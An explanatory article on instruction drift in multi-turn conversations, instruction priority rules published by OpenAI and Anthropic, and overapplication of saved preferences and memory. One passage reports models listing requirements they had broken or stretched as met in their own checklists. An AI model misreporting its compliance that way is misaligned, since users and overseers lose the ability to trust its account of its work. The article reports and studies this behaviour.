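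The kind of instruction also matters. Across the 14 models in *ComplexIF* (2026), replies met 90.6 per cent of the requirements that users routinely state, such as keeping a persona or staying within a topic, but only 37.5 per cent of those for precise control of form. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every precise requirement in 48.4 per cent of the conversations that tested them. Much of the failure came from difficulty with the individual requirements rather than from drift. Still, someone who asks for a friendly tutor can expect better results than someone who asks for a fixed number of words in every paragraph.

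### Why models stop following instructions

One proposed explanation for drift is that the original instruction competes with more text for attention as a conversation grows. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the context influences the next token. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds, which they thought was partly due to this competition. The paper also raises the possibility that models lack a way to strengthen their focus on a task as distractions accumulate, and that sycophancy makes the problem worse.

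An example in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) partly fits the first explanation. The user asked for every reply to begin with the letter "r". An ordinary system did this on turn 1 but not on turns 4 or 10. A second system, which kept the instruction separate from the conversation and explicitly included it in each input, also failed on turn 4 but succeeded on turn 10. Making an instruction prominent may help but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

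Training on short exchanges may also contribute. *DIAL* (2026) describes a way of training models to follow an instruction to a chosen degree. When the training examples were all single exchanges, the model's overall score fell to 0.75 by the tenth turn of a conversation. When half of the examples began with one to four unrelated turns, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

Models can drift from instructions that they can still restate accurately. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with five to eight firm requirements, such as a budget limit. Over six turns, the user pressed for improvements with messages such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the requirements in a separate copy of the conversation.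 The restatements were 97.3 per cent accurate on average, and most of the errors came from replies that were cut short.

Yet many final proposals broke or stretched a requirement that the model had just restated correctly. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this happened in 7.9 per cent of GPT-5.4's conversations, 75 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 93.4 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figures were 42.1, 98.7 and 96.1 per cent. Most of the cases Opus flagged were stretched requirements rather than clear violations. Human raters found at least one clear violation in 36.6 per cent of the proposals written under pressure and 7.7 per cent of those written in a single reply.

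Reminders helped only some models. In one version, Kruthof had the models review the brief after turns 2 and 4. The table gives the share of conversations in which the final proposal broke or stretched a requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 judged every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which GPT-5.4 judged, so Sonnet's figures aren't comparable with the rest.

| Model | Without reminders | With two reminders |
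|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 86.8% |

Asking a model whether it followed the instructions can't replace checking its work. Most of the models' final proposals included a checklist of the requirements. Five of the models listed 229 requirements that they had broken or stretched. They marked 223 of these as met and flagged none as a problem.

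Some of this behaviour may be obedience to the user's latest message. A request to add a component conflicts with a tight budget, so the model has to choose between them. The conflict is plainer in *Drift No More?* (2025), where the user first asks for a formal academic tone and then for a more conversational one. Most people would want the model to follow the second request. A user who wants to keep the earlier instruction can repeat it in the new request, as in "Make it more novel, but stay within the original budget."

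### Which instruction has priority

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for such conflicts. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late 2025 version, ranks instructions in this order:

1. root rules, which nobody can override;
2. system rules, which OpenAI sets and can vary through system messages;
3. instructions from developers who build products on the model;
4. instructions from users;
5. guidelines, which are defaults that developers and users can override, even by implication.

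If two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier. Text in a web page or file has no authority by default, so a recipe site can't change an answer by including the words "recommend our saucepans". Mowshowitz considers the autumn 2026 version of the document broadly similar.

By this ranking, if a developer tells the assistant to "Talk like a pirate!", as in OpenAI's example, and a user asks for plain English, the assistant should keep talking like a pirate unless the developer allows the change. Ordinary ChatGPT has no such developer, so users can turn the pirate style on or off themselves. The Model Spec notes that asking for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

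Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar but less rigid order. Claude should generally give most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), then to users. An operator can, for example, limit Claude to questions about the operator's software or stop users from changing the language of the replies. But operators can't turn Claude against users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look for help elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A few prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, apply no matter who gives the instruction.

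Saving an instruction doesn't let it override higher-ranking rules. A user can expect a general assistant to follow the saved instruction "Always give me vegetarian recipes", because no higher rule conflicts with it, but saving "Never refuse anything I ask" will still get them a refusal when they ask how to make a nerve agent. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*, the model can refuse or ignore saved instructions that lead to replies against the company's usage policies. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* also lists information that Claude won't save even if the user asks, including government ID numbers and immigration status.

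A user's own settings can conflict too. In ChatGPT, a saved memory that the user prefers serious replies can override a playful personality setting. An instruction in the chat can also override it, which lets the user make an exception without changing their settings.

### When a saved preference affects the wrong answer

Someone who has saved a preference for vegetarian recipes might ask what to feed a kitten. Kittens need meat, so an assistant that applied the preference would give harmful advice.

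In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied how models apply feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". Models given such feedback in the prompt also applied it where it was irrelevant. With existing methods, models that followed the feedback better where it belonged also tended to change their other answers more. Making models follow saved instructions more strictly could therefore lead them to misapply those instructions more often.

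Their remedy was to train the model on examples of where the feedback does and doesn't apply. Suppose the feedback is to answer specific Python questions with code alone. GPT-4 first wrote requests to which this applied, such as one for a basic queue in Python, and near misses, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The researchers added unrelated requests, such as when the Haitian revolution began. The model answered all of them without the feedback, then revised its answers to the first group to follow it. Training minimised the sum of three losses:

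$$L = L_{\text{revise}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{unrelated}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{near}}$$

The first loss falls as the model learns to prefer its revised answers to the originals. The other two fall as it keeps its original answers to the unrelated requests and near misses, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights of these two losses. The trained model followed the feedback about as well as a model with the feedback in its prompt, and overgeneralised 30 per cent less. Users can't train a model this way themselves, but OpenAI says it uses data from custom instructions to teach its models to adapt "without overdoing it".

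Memory adds another source of error because the product can retrieve the wrong information before the model misapplies it. *OP-Bench* (2026) argues that earlier memory tests rewarded assistants for using stored information and overlooked excessive personalisation. Newer tests check whether the assistant should have used the information at all. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) uses situations in which a saved preference applies to varying degrees and the model has to infer what the user wants. *PairPref* (2026) describes HUSH-Bench, which tests whether an assistant brings up sensitive history uninvited. It compares replies with and without memory, and includes cases where the user invites the assistant to use that history.

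Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that personal information can also make a model agree with the user too readily. A user's preferences may influence a reply even if the reply doesn't mention them.

Stating when a preference applies should help, as in "When I ask for recipes for myself, make them vegetarian." But this doesn't always work, since the feedback about emails to the boss also stated its scope. Putting an instruction where other chats can't use it is more reliable. ChatGPT and Claude both let users write instructions for a single project, and Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* confirms that Claude's apply only to chats within that project.

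If an answer seems oddly personal, ChatGPT may list the memories or past chats that contributed to it under "Sources", though the list can be incomplete. Gemini may show a "Your saved info" label, but the label is sometimes wrong, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Some Gemini subscribers can also choose "Try without personalization", which writes the reply again without the saved information. Turning personalisation off partway through a chat is less thorough, because Google says Gemini can still use the earlier part of the conversation. If that part includes a reply based on the unwanted preference, it's better to start a new chat with personalisation off.
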